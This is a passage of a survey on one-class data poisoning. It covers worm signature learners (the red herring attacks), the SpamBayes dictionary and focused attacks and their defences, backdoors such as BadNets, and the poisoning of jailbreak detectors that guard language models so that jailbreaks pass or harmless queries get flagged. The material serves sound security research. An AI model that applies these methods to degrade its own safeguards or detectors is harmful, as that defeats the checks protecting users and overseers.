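# Poisoning a classifier through one class of its training data

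## What an attacker can do with one class of training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and many classifiers that protect computer systems have only two. A spam filter separates spam from legitimate mail, and an intrusion detector separates attacks from normal network traffic. A jailbreak detector checks the queries sent to a language model and flags jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful output from the model. The category the classifier is meant to catch is called the unsafe class, or positive class, and the other is called the safe class.

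Engineers usually build a classifier by collecting examples, labeling each one with its class, and letting a training algorithm find a rule that reproduces the labels. For example, an email advertising fake watches and the label "spam" together make one training sample. Attackers often supply the examples of the unsafe class.

In one-class poisoning, the attacker can add or alter training samples of only one class and cannot set labels. A spammer, for example, can write as much spam as he likes, but the defender will label it as spam, and the spammer cannot tamper with the defender's collection of legitimate mail. Since 2006 researchers have studied how much damage such an attacker can still do, first to worm detectors and spam filters and most recently to the detectors that guard language models.

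### The two errors and how poisoning causes them

A false positive is a safe input that the classifier flags, such as a job offer sent to the spam folder. A false negative is an unsafe input that the classifier passes, such as a phishing email sent to the inbox. The false positive rate is the share of safe inputs that the classifier flags, so a spam filter that flags 10 of 1,000 legitimate messages has a false positive rate of 1%. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier passes.

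An attacker may want a classifier to produce false negatives or false positives. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, mention a virus author, who wants false negatives so that the virus gets past the filter, and an unscrupulous merchant, who wants false positives so that a security system blocks traffic to a competitor's shop. Spammers can also benefit from false positives. If a filter hides enough real mail, its user will probably switch it off, which lets all the spam through.

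An attacker can cause either error through data poisoning, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes an attacker who supplies a malware detector with malicious training files that also have features common in harmless ones, which causes the detector to start blocking harmless PDFs.

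The reason this works lies in how training usually proceeds. In the notation of Barreno and colleagues, a common type of algorithm picks the rule

f* = argmin_f Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over all training samples. For each sample, x is the input, y is its label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and ℓ is a penalty for a prediction that disagrees with the label. The last term penalises complicated rules. The sum doesn't depend on who wrote each sample. An attacker who wrote 60 of 6,000 samples contributes 1% of the penalty terms, and the algorithm will fit the rule to those samples if doing so adds little to the penalties on the others. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned, which here is 1%.

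Some poisoning gives the classifier a backdoor, a learned rule that changes its prediction when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. NIST gives BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, as the earliest case. The attack added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. After training, the classifier assigned that class to images with the patch.

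Backdoors suit attackers who want false negatives, because these attackers write the inputs themselves and can include the trigger. Attackers who want false positives usually can't add a trigger to the inputs they are targeting. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer who wants a filter to treat a competitor's email as spam but cannot edit that email. The retailer would have to make the filter respond to something the messages already contain, such as the competitor's name.

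### Why attackers often write the unsafe class

Detectors go out of date as attackers change their methods. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, describe the result as a reactive arms race in which attackers study the defence and devise a new attack, and the designer then collects samples of it and typically retrains the classifier on them. The attacker therefore supplies part of the next training set. The defender still decides on the labels and can take the safe samples from a different source.

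Malware detection is similar. Attackers can submit files to threat intelligence platforms, where, according to NIST, antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. Contributing to a spam filter's training data is even easier. In an example from Shafahi and colleagues, a retailer could do so just by sending email to people inside the organisation that collects the data.

Rapid Response is a recent method for updating jailbreak detectors. It generates many variants of each newly seen jailbreak and retrains the detector on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards use this method. The paper assumes an attacker who can submit jailbreaks to this process and change their wording, provided that each one still works as a jailbreak, but who cannot change the labels or the harmless samples. In the paper's experiments, the safe half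 of the training set came from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and the unsafe half was built from collected jailbreaks, so an attacker who submits jailbreaks can influence only the unsafe half.

It is hard to say how often attackers exploit control of one class outside a laboratory. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, since it requires some control over training, and lists only a few incidents. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious mail would get through. In another incident, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make VirusTotal misclassify that family. Both services kept updating their classifiers on newly received samples. These incidents are evidence that attackers deliberately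 write training data, but NIST does not break them down by class, so they don't show that one class was enough.

### How researchers first classified the attacker's powers

Barreno and colleagues published a preliminary taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in 2006 and extended it in 2010. It has three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the weaknesses of the finished classifier.
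- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives. An availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually through false positives.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack aims at a particular input, an indiscriminate attack at a wide range of them.

The three axes are independent, which makes eight kinds of attack, although Barreno and colleagues add that each axis is a spectrum. One-class poisoning is causative by definition, but it could in principle fall anywhere on the other two axes.

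The taxonomy has no axis for the class that the attacker's samples end up in, but two hypothetical attacks in the same work suggest why one would be useful. In the first, an attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked sends spam padded with ordinary words. This mail enters training as spam, and the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam. In the second, a spammer prepares for a future campaign by sending harmless messages that contain the campaign's words in a different order. These messages enter training as legitimate mail, and a filter that uses only single words learns to associate the words with legitimate mail. Both attackers put words into the class they want the filter to associate them with, but they need access to opposite classes.

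Barreno and colleagues deal with labels in their threat model instead. They note that the defender can sometimes safely assume that the attacker does not choose the labels, for example where people label the training data carefully by hand. They also treat the fraction of the data under the attacker's control as an important limit. Biggio and colleagues, whose framework first appeared in a journal in 2014, made the class explicit. Their list of an attacker's capabilities includes how many samples, and which ones, the attacker controls in each class. They also write the distribution of the data as a product,

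p(X, Y) = p(Y) · p(X | Y)

where p(Y) is the share of each class and p(X | Y) describes what samples look like within a class. In these terms, one-class poisoning of the unsafe class changes p(X | unsafe), may change p(Y) if the attacker adds samples, and leaves p(X | safe) exactly as it was.

It is safer to name the error an attack causes than to call it an availability or integrity attack, because NIST uses those terms differently from Barreno and colleagues. For NIST, an availability attack through poisoning typically degrades the classifier on all inputs, while targeted and backdoor attacks are integrity violations whichever error they produce. An attack that makes a filter reject one company's mail is therefore an availability attack in the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues but an integrity violation in NIST's.

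### "Label flipping" and "clean-label"

Label flipping usually means changing training labels, as in NIST's definition. For example, an attacker might label a spam message as legitimate so that the classifier learns from the wrong label. The abstract of *Rapid Poison* instead uses the term for a change in the trained detector's predictions, from safe to unsafe or the reverse. A one-class attacker can cause that change but cannot flip training labels, because the defender sets them all. A reader who misses the difference could easily conclude that Huang and colleagues let their attacker change training labels, which their threat model rules out.

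"Clean-label" has a broad and a strict sense. NIST uses it for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned samples. Shafahi and colleagues also require that the poisoned samples look correctly labelled to an expert. In one of their experiments, they alter a picture of a frog so slightly that a person would still call it a frog, but the classifier's internal representation of it moves close to that of a particular airplane picture. This attack is clean-label in the strict sense because nobody has tampered with the label "frog" and the label is still true.

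An attack can meet the condition about control but fail the one about content. Huang and colleagues get harmless questions into a process whose entire output the defender labels as unsafe. Their attacker never touches a label, but a person who read one of these questions would say that its "unsafe" label is wrong. A defender who compared labels with content could therefore find the harmless questions, but would see nothing wrong with the frog.

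In a dirty-label attack, such as BadNets, the attacker gives poisoned samples a wrong label. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label attacks, but make more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do.

### The class under control and the error the attacker wants

The difficulty of a one-class attack depends mostly on the combination of the class the attacker can write to (the label his samples will end up with) and the error he wants the classifier to make.

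| | Wants false positives | Wants false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes to the unsafe class** | Easy: put a feature of safe inputs into unsafe samples | Hard: make a feature point to the safe class without touching that class |
| **Writes to the safe class** | Hard: make a feature point to the unsafe class without touching that class | Easy: put a feature into safe samples, and later into the attack |

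A little arithmetic shows how lopsided this is. Take a filter that simply counts how often a word occurs in each class. Let p be the word's frequency in the honest unsafe samples, q its frequency in the attacker's samples, and α the attacker's share of the unsafe class. The filter then finds the word in unsafe samples with frequency

(1 − α)p + αq

Suppose there are 3,000 safe and 3,000 unsafe samples, and the attacker wrote 60 of the unsafe ones. The poisoning rate is then 1% of all samples, and α, the attacker's share of the unsafe class, is 2%. Suppose a particular word occurs in 1% of the honest samples in each class. If the attacker puts it into all 60 of his samples, its frequency in the unsafe class rises to almost 3%, about three times its frequency in the safe class, and the word becomes a sign that a sample is unsafe.

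If the attacker wants the word to count as a sign of legitimate mail, the most he can do is leave it out of all 60 messages. That lowers its frequency in the unsafe class from 1% to 0.98%, which would hardly change a filter that counts words.

Barreno and colleagues noticed the same asymmetry when they examined attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. Their attacker could produce only training messages labeled as spam. They remark that an attacker who could also produce messages labeled as legitimate would find it easier to cause false negatives, but would gain little for causing false positives.

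The main published cases fit into the grid as follows:

- **Worm detectors (2006):** the attacker writes worm traffic, in one version to get harmless traffic blocked (easy) and in another to get the worm through (hard).
- **Spam filters (2008):** the attacker writes spam and wants legitimate mail blocked (easy).
- **Image classifiers:** the attacker alters images only in the class that he wants other images to fall into (easy).
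- **Text and malware classifiers:** the attacker supplies correctly labelled samples of the class he wants to be mistaken for, such as harmless programs, so that malware with the same trigger passes (easy).
- **Jailbreak detectors, harmless queries (2026):** the attacker writes to the unsafe class and wants ordinary questions flagged (easy).
- **Jailbreak detectors, harmful queries (2026):** the attacker writes to the unsafe class and wants jailbreaks passed (hard).

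"Easy" refers only to the direction the feature has to point. An attacker in an easy cell may still struggle, for instance because the classifier already has better features and doesn't need the trigger.

Huang and colleagues let the attacker modify only jailbreaks, a restriction they call "unexplored by prior work". That seems too strong, because the attacks on worm detectors and SpamBayes also poisoned only the unsafe class, and one of the worm attacks even aimed to cause false negatives. In that attack, as Barreno and colleagues summarise it, the attacker puts a spurious feature into every malicious training sample, the learner treats the feature as a necessary part of the attack, and the real worm passes because it lacks the feature. In the 2026 Omission Attack, a jailbreak instead passes because it contains a concept that the attacker removed from unsafe training samples. Neither attack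 would do much to a filter that weighs each word separately by how often it occurs in each class, so both depend heavily on how the particular classifier learns.

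## Worm signatures learned from the attacker's own traffic

A worm is a program that exploits a flaw in server software to break into a machine and uses that machine to attack others. Intrusion detection systems block known worms with signatures, which are byte patterns that appear in a worm's traffic but rarely in other traffic. In the early 2000s, security experts wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a new worm came out. This was too slow, so several research groups built programs that learn signatures from captured traffic.

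Newsome, Karp and Song presented one such program in *Polygraph* (2005) and published attacks on it in *Paragraph* (2006). These attacks are an early case of causing false negatives by controlling only the unsafe class.

### How Polygraph learned a signature

Polygraph was designed for polymorphic worms, which encrypt their code differently for each infection so that two copies have few bytes in common. Some bytes still can't change, because the worm usually has to send certain keywords to steer the server to the flawed code, and a memory address that makes the server run the attacker's instructions. Newsome and colleagues looked at more than fifteen known flaws and found that exploiting nearly all of them required such fixed bytes.

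A separate detector sorted captured traffic into a malicious pool and an innocuous pool, the unsafe and safe classes of the training set. Polygraph then searched the malicious pool for tokens, byte strings that recur across samples. Its simplest type of signature, the conjunction signature, listed every token that occurred in all the malicious samples, and traffic matched only if it contained every token on the list. For one worm that attacked DNS servers, the signature consisted of two tokens totaling five bytes. It matched every test copy of the worm and had a 0% false positive rate on a million harmless DNS flows.

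Three worm samples were enough to learn the right signature. With only two, the signature also included tokens that the samples shared by coincidence, and it missed all other copies of the worm. The attacks in *Paragraph* deliberately create samples that share such irrelevant tokens.

### Correct labels, misleading samples

The worm's author writes everything in the malicious pool. The exploit requires a few specific bytes, and the author can choose the rest.

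The attacker doesn't need any wrong labels. The detector that sorts the traffic can be a tool that closely monitors the server as it runs and reports a request only if it takes control of the server. Such tools are too slow to filter all traffic, but they label accurately. Newsome and colleagues call an adversary "delusive" if he supplies correctly labelled samples with misleading features. His attack is therefore clean-label in the strict sense.

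The poisoning rate can be very low. In *Polygraph*'s experiments with web traffic, the innocuous pool held 45,111 flows and the malicious pool at most 100. An attacker who wrote all 100 would have poisoned about 0.2% of the training set but 100% of the unsafe class. The attacks on conjunction signatures depend on the attacker's share of the unsafe class.

### The red herring attack

Suppose a worm needs two tokens, A and B, to break into a server. Its author adds three useless tokens, x, y and z, to every copy. These are the red herrings. Monitors capture some copies, the detector correctly labels them as worm traffic, and Polygraph lists the tokens they share. The signature is now

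A and B and x and y and z

The signature fits the training data perfectly. The worm's author then releases copies without z, which still break into servers because the break-in needs only A and B. These copies don't match the signature, so they get through. Once a monitor captures one of them, Polygraph removes z from the signature, and the author stops including y.

| Tokens in the new copies | Tokens the signature requires | Result |
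|---|---|---|
| A, B, x, y | A, B, x, y, z | Passes |
| A, B, x | A, B, x, y | Passes |
| A, B | A, B, x | Passes |
| A, B | A, B | Blocked |

The attack relies on a limitation that Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues describe in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities* (2007). A conjunction signature can require a token to be present but never to be absent, so adding something to a worm can't get it past the signature. The worm's author has to make the signature require a token that he can later leave out, which is the reverse of the Omission Attack.

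A red herring x must also appear in every malicious sample, because a single captured copy without x, whoever sent it, would remove x from the signature. An attacker who wrote only 2% of the unsafe class could not add any token to the signature this way, although 2% was enough against the word-counting filter described earlier.

Polygraph has a variant for pools that contain several worms or some stray harmless traffic. It groups similar samples and learns one signature per group, so a red herring only has to be in every sample of a group to enter that group's signature. Grouping doesn't help the defender. Suppose one signature requires the red herrings x, y and z besides the real tokens, and another requires w, x and y. A worm then has to contain x, y and either w or z to match a signature. If Polygraph had merged the groups, x and y would have been enough.

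### Dropping the tokens in turn or at random

*Paragraph* calls the version in the table the Dropped Red Herring attack. With k red herrings, the false negative rate stays at 100% until the monitors have captured about k samples, then falls to 0%. The worm's author has to notice when each new signature comes out. Dropping a token too early wastes it, but dropping one late does the attack little harm.

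The Randomized Red Herring attack needs no such timing. Each copy of the worm includes each of the k tokens with probability p. After the monitors have captured s samples, the chance that a given token was in all of them is pˢ, so the signature contains about k·pˢ red herrings. A new copy matches only if it happens to include all of these, which gives an expected false negative rate of

F(s) = 1 − p^(k·pˢ)

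A high p puts more red herrings into the signature, but it also makes new copies more likely to include them all. For a pool of s samples, the author does best with p = e^(−1/s). With 400 red herrings the formula gives these false negative rates:

| Samples captured | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 500 | about 0% | 15% | 22% |

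A low p thus hides nearly all copies for a short time, and a high p hides a minority of them for much longer.

Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with an exploit against a real web server, and the results followed it. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they turned into 400 two-byte tokens, so the red herrings didn't make the worm longer. For each pool size, they generated the samples, had Polygraph learn a signature, and tested it on 1,000 new copies.

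The attack did much less harm to Hamsa, a similar system from 2006. With 400 tokens, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worm copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. Hamsa stops adding tokens once the signature is rare enough in innocuous traffic, so its signatures include fewer red herrings. Polygraph's conjunction learner includes every token it finds, which makes it unusually vulnerable.

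### How far the worm would spread

A signature that arrives after 400 samples may be too late. *Paragraph* estimates the damage with a model of a worm that scans internet addresses at random. The model has a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 addresses that the defender monitors. Between one capture and the next, the worm reaches any given vulnerable machine with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the signature blocks nothing until the monitors have s samples, the infected share by then is about

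1 − 0.999ˢ

The model assumes that five samples of an ordinary polymorphic worm are enough to learn a signature, and by then the worm has infected 0.5% of the machines. With 400 dropped red herrings, the share is 33%. With the randomised version at p = 0.999, it is 30.5%.

These figures come from a model and depend heavily on the number of monitored addresses. With 10,000 addresses instead of 1,000, the model gives about 4% for the dropped version. Other assumptions favour the defender, most importantly that each new signature reaches every machine instantly. Nobody could check the estimate against a real outbreak, because systems that learned worm signatures automatically were not yet widely used.

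### Attacks on Bayes learners

Polygraph could also learn a Bayes signature, which gives each token a weight instead of requiring every token to be present. The weight is the token's frequency in the malicious pool divided by its frequency in the innocuous pool. The signature multiplies the weights of the tokens in a piece of traffic and flags the traffic if the product is above a threshold. Polygraph chooses the threshold so that the signature flags no more than a set share of the innocuous pool.

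Red herrings fail here, as the 2005 paper had predicted. They don't occur in innocuous traffic, so they don't change the threshold, and a worm that drops them still scores high enough on A and B to be detected. This depends on how Polygraph sets the threshold. If it used the highest threshold that still catches every malicious sample, red herrings would raise the threshold, and copies of the worm without them would go undetected.

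Newsome and colleagues found another attack that does work, the Correlated Outlier attack. Its spurious tokens come from legitimate traffic. Suppose one uncommon type of request makes up 5% of the innocuous pool and always contains the same ten tokens, which occur in no other innocuous request. The attacker puts a random three of the ten into each copy of the worm. Each token then occurs in 30% of malicious samples and 5% of innocuous ones, so its weight is 6. A worm copy scores 6³ times the combined weight of its real tokens, while a legitimate request of the uncommon type scores 6¹⁰. The legitimate request scores higher unless the real tokens' combined weight exceeds 6⁷, or about 280,000.

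The attack works because the learner treats the ten tokens as independent evidence, although they always appear together in legitimate traffic. Any threshold that catches the worm therefore also flags legitimate requests containing these tokens. A defender who allows a false positive rate of 5% or more can catch the worm but blocks all of those requests. The Polygraph experiments used a limit of 0.001%, which would force the threshold above the score of every worm copy and produce 100% false negatives. Collecting more samples doesn't help because the proportions stay the same.

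So the attacker causes false negatives indirectly. He makes some tokens count as signs of a worm, which is easy because he writes the unsafe class, and the defender's own limit on false positives then makes the classifier miss worms. His main difficulty is that he can't see the innocuous pool, so he has to guess which tokens occur together in it at a suitable rate. *Paragraph* calculates that the attack still works when this guess is quite far off.

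The paper also considers stronger attackers. One puts specially built harmless traffic into the malicious pool, which is still one-class poisoning but makes some labels false. Another also plants tokens in the innocuous pool, so it needs access to both classes.

### Limits on any learner of this kind

Hamsa did better against these attacks, but *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) showed that, under certain assumptions, no learner can escape them altogether.

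They assume that the true signature is a conjunction of n tokens and never changes. For each true token, the attacker can create lookalikes that the learner cannot tell apart from it. The true token and its lookalikes form a "reflecting set" of size r, which leaves rⁿ possible signatures. The learner receives one byte string at a time, predicts whether it is malicious, and then gets the correct label. It may update after every string and represent its rule in any form. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm and features, but not necessarily how the defender has tuned it.

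The bounds are on the number of mistakes the attacker can force. The last column is for a worm with two true tokens and 200 lookalikes for each (n = 2, r = 201), with logarithms to base 2.

| Learner | Forced mistakes, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, both errors allowed | n log r | about 15 |
| Randomised, both errors allowed | ½ n log r on average | about 8 |
| No false positives allowed | n(r − 1) false negatives | 400 |
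| No false negatives allowed | rⁿ − 1 false positives | 40,400 |

The bound for a deterministic learner follows from a halving argument. The attacker presents a string that contains half of one reflecting set and everything from the others. Whichever label the learner predicts, some true signature consistent with all earlier labels makes it wrong, and the mistake rules out only half of the split set. The attacker can do this log r times for each of the n tokens, forcing n log r mistakes. The existing Winnow algorithm comes close to this bound, making at most n(log r + log n) mistakes.

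A learner that isn't allowed any false alarms does much worse, because it must require every token it hasn't yet ruled out. The attacker can remove the lookalikes one by one, causing a missed attack each time, so 400 lookalikes lead to 400 misses, as in the Dropped Red Herring attack. This bound fits one-class poisoning best because the attacker forces every mistake with real, correctly labelled attacks. The two bounds for learners that are allowed both kinds of error also involve harmless strings.

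A learner can do better if it is allowed a few errors of the forbidden kind. A learner that must make fewer than t false positives faces at least (n − t)(r − 1) false negatives, and one that must make fewer than t false negatives faces at least r^(n/(t+1)) − 1 false positives.

All these numbers are finite because each mistake gives the learner information about a fixed target. If the true signature could change, the learner might never converge.

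Venkataraman and colleagues also found that the bounds are weaker when a learner only has to be right about attacks and harmless traffic that regularly occurs, as is the case in practice. Let d be the largest share of the true tokens that appear together in normal traffic. The deterministic bound then drops to log r / log(1/d) for learners that add up token weights and compare the sum with a threshold. If a worm has ten true tokens and at most five of them appear together in normal traffic, d is 0.5, and with r = 201 the bound falls from about 77 mistakes to about 8.

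## A spam filter trained on the attacker's mail

The Correlated Outlier attack turns tokens from legitimate traffic into signs of a worm, but Newsome and colleagues did not test it on a running system. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tried a similar idea on SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They found that an attacker who wrote 1% of its training messages could make the filter useless.

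The attacker sends email to an organisation that regularly retrains its spam filter on the mail its staff receive. He can write anything in the message body but has little control over the header, and his messages are always labelled as spam in the training data. That label is correct, so the attack is clean-label in the strict sense. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker also has to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

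### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of headers and web addresses. It then gives each token w a score between 0 (found only in legitimate mail) and 1 (found only in spam):

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S is the number of spam messages in the training set and N_S(w) is the number of those that contain w. N_H and N_H(w) are the same counts for legitimate mail, which spam researchers call "ham". Repeating a word within a message doesn't change these counts.

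A token that occurs in a single training message would score 0 or 1 on very thin evidence, so SpamBayes smooths the score:

f(w) = s/(s + N(w)) · x + N(w)/(s + N(w)) · P(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages of either class that contain w, x is the score of a token the filter has never seen, and s is the weight given to x. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1. As N(w) grows, f(w) approaches P(w).

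To score a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. Words that are missing from the message don't count at all. The filter combines the n chosen scores with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. In the notation of Nelson's thesis:

S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log(1 − f(w)))

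I = (1 + S − H) / 2

χ²₂ₙ(·) is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If most of the tokens point to spam, S is close to 1, H is close to 0, and the message score I is close to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. For legitimate mail, Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" nearly as bad as "spam", since the user then has to sort through the unsure messages himself.

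### What 101 messages do to a word

Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and a certain word occurs in 50 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its unsmoothed score is 0. The attacker now sends 101 messages that all contain the word, which raises N_S to 5,101 and N_S(w) to 101. The new score is

P(w) = (5,000 × 101) / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 50) = 505,000 / 760,050 ≈ 0.66

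Smoothing barely changes this. The word was strong evidence of legitimate mail and is now weak evidence of spam, although the attacker wrote only 1% of the training set and about 2% of the spam.

The effect depends on how common the word is in legitimate mail. For words that didn't occur in spam before the attack, the formulas give these smoothed scores:

| Legitimate messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
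|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | over 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

After the attack, a word that occurs in a tenth of all legitimate mail still counts as a sign of legitimate mail. Rarer words, such as a client's name, now count as signs of spam, and so do words that are new to the filter.

Weak evidence also adds up. A message with 20 tokens that each score 0.66 scores about 0.84, which is "unsure". With 150 such tokens, it scores about 0.93 and goes to the spam folder.

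### The dictionary attack

Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. An attacker who wants to block as much legitimate mail as possible should therefore include as many words as he can. Nelson and colleagues call this the dictionary attack and tested three versions. The first contained every possible token, which is only feasible in a simulation. The second contained the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary, and the third contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups.

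The mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on emails from the energy company Enron. The main training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attack messages made up between 0.1% and 10% of the total. At 1%, or 101 messages, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell version did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings that people use in email.

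Barreno and colleagues later published a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with a poisoning rate of 1%. Legitimate mail fared as follows:

| Attack | Labelled legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell words | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

About ten messages were enough for this. The score formula uses only the fraction of messages in each class that contain a word, so poisoning a smaller training set takes proportionally fewer attack messages. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, likewise found little difference between training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

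The poisoning rate understates the size of the attack because each message contains a whole dictionary. At a rate of 2%, the 204 Usenet messages contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set. A defender who looked at message length would probably notice them. When the paper came out, Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that the filter could limit how many tokens it learns from any one message (Mason, 2008).

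Mason also doubted that spammers did this in practice. He had co-written a report on a very similar attack in 2004 and had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that, in that earlier work, adding common English words to spam reduced a filter's precision (the share of flagged messages that really are spam) from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Nelson's thesis reproduces some real emails that look suspiciously like dictionary or focused attacks, with many rare words and no advertisement, but this doesn't show that anyone sent them to poison a filter.

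### The focused attack

An attacker may want to block one particular message instead. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam that mentions competing companies, their products and their employees, so the filter learns to treat these names as signs of spam. He needs far fewer words than in the dictionary attack, but he has to guess which words the bid will contain.

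To simulate this, the researchers picked legitimate messages at random as targets and let the attacker guess each word of a target with a fixed probability. The training set had 5,000 messages, half of them spam. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. The paper describes these 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is only 6% of 5,000. With 100 attack messages (a poisoning rate of about 2%) and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

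Later experiments by the same group found a much stronger effect. Barreno's thesis reports that nearly all targets were misclassified at a rate of 2% with half the words known. Barreno and colleagues give these results for a rate of 1% and training sets of about 1,000 messages:

| Words guessed | Target labelled unsure | Target labelled spam |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 71% | 23% |
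| 90% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 14% | 86% |

It's unclear why the first experiment gave such a low figure. According to all three works, however, the attacker doesn't need to know the whole message. The scores of the words he guesses rise a lot, and those of the words he misses fall only slightly.

### Rejecting messages that harm accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures each new message's effect on the filter before adding it to the training set. The defender trains two small filters, one with the message and one without, and compares their errors on messages whose labels he knows. If the new message causes many more errors, he rejects it.

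In the first test, the defender trained each small filter on 20 messages and checked it on 50 others, repeating this with five random samples. RONI rejected every dictionary message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4.

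Barreno and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale. They rejected a message if its effect on accuracy was more than three standard deviations worse than the median effect of known messages. RONI again caught every dictionary message, and the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail recovered to 95%, close to the 97% it had without any attack or defence.

RONI also had drawbacks in the larger test. It wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Training took about 100 times as long, although the researchers hadn't optimised their code. They also worried that RONI might reject a new type of spam because it looks unlike earlier spam, which would slow the learning that retraining is meant to provide. However, the filter's detection of ordinary spam rose from 80% to 87% after RONI removed some harmless messages from the training set, perhaps because those messages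 were confusing.

RONI mostly failed against the focused attack. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when he had guessed all of them. In the second case, the filter still misclassified 79% of the targets. The defender can only measure damage to messages he already has, but a focused attack targets one that hasn't arrived yet. That message's words may hardly occur in the messages he uses for the check.

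### Adjusting the thresholds

The other defence leaves the attack messages in the training set and changes the thresholds between "legitimate", "unsure" and "spam". A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail after the attack, new thresholds could separate the two again.

The defender trains the filter on half of the training set and scores the other half. For each possible threshold t, he computes

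g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

g(t) is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of the threshold t. It's small for a low threshold and large for a high one. One version of the defence sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. The other version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower range for "unsure".

In a preliminary experiment with dictionary attacks, the defended filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Users would get most of their legitimate mail back but would have to sort the spam by hand, so the defence only partly restores the filter. Fixed thresholds were only part of the problem, because the attack also made the two classes' scores overlap.

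### Why this is the easy case

Both attacks on SpamBayes add features to the attacker's own class to cause false positives. In the worked example, the attacker raised N_S(w) from 0 to 101 without access to legitimate mail.

Getting spam through is much harder for an attacker who writes only spam, because leaving a word out of his messages barely lowers the word's score. If a word never occurs in legitimate mail, its unsmoothed score stays at 1 however much spam he sends. Nelson's thesis examines an attack meant to get spam delivered, but in the basic version of that attack, the attack messages enter training as legitimate mail.

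Graham-Cumming had tested the harder attack, getting spam delivered, on a different Bayesian filter. The filter retrained itself on every message it received, and its estimate of how strongly a word indicates spam depended on how often the word occurred across all spam. He therefore tried to lower the estimates for real spam words by sending spam messages that each contained one random made-up word. It took 341,700 of these messages, 100 for each of the 3,417 real spam messages in the test, to get 101 of the real ones delivered.

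## Image classifiers poisoned only in the target class

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so an attacker can change a word's score whatever else his messages contain. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and training adjusts all their weights together to reduce errors on the training set. If a network already recognises an image's class from its content, a signal added by the attacker reduces the error very little, and the network may hardly learn it.

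The attackers in this section alter training images only in the target class, the class they want the network to assign to images of other things. This is the easy case, but early attacks still had to alter a large part of the class.

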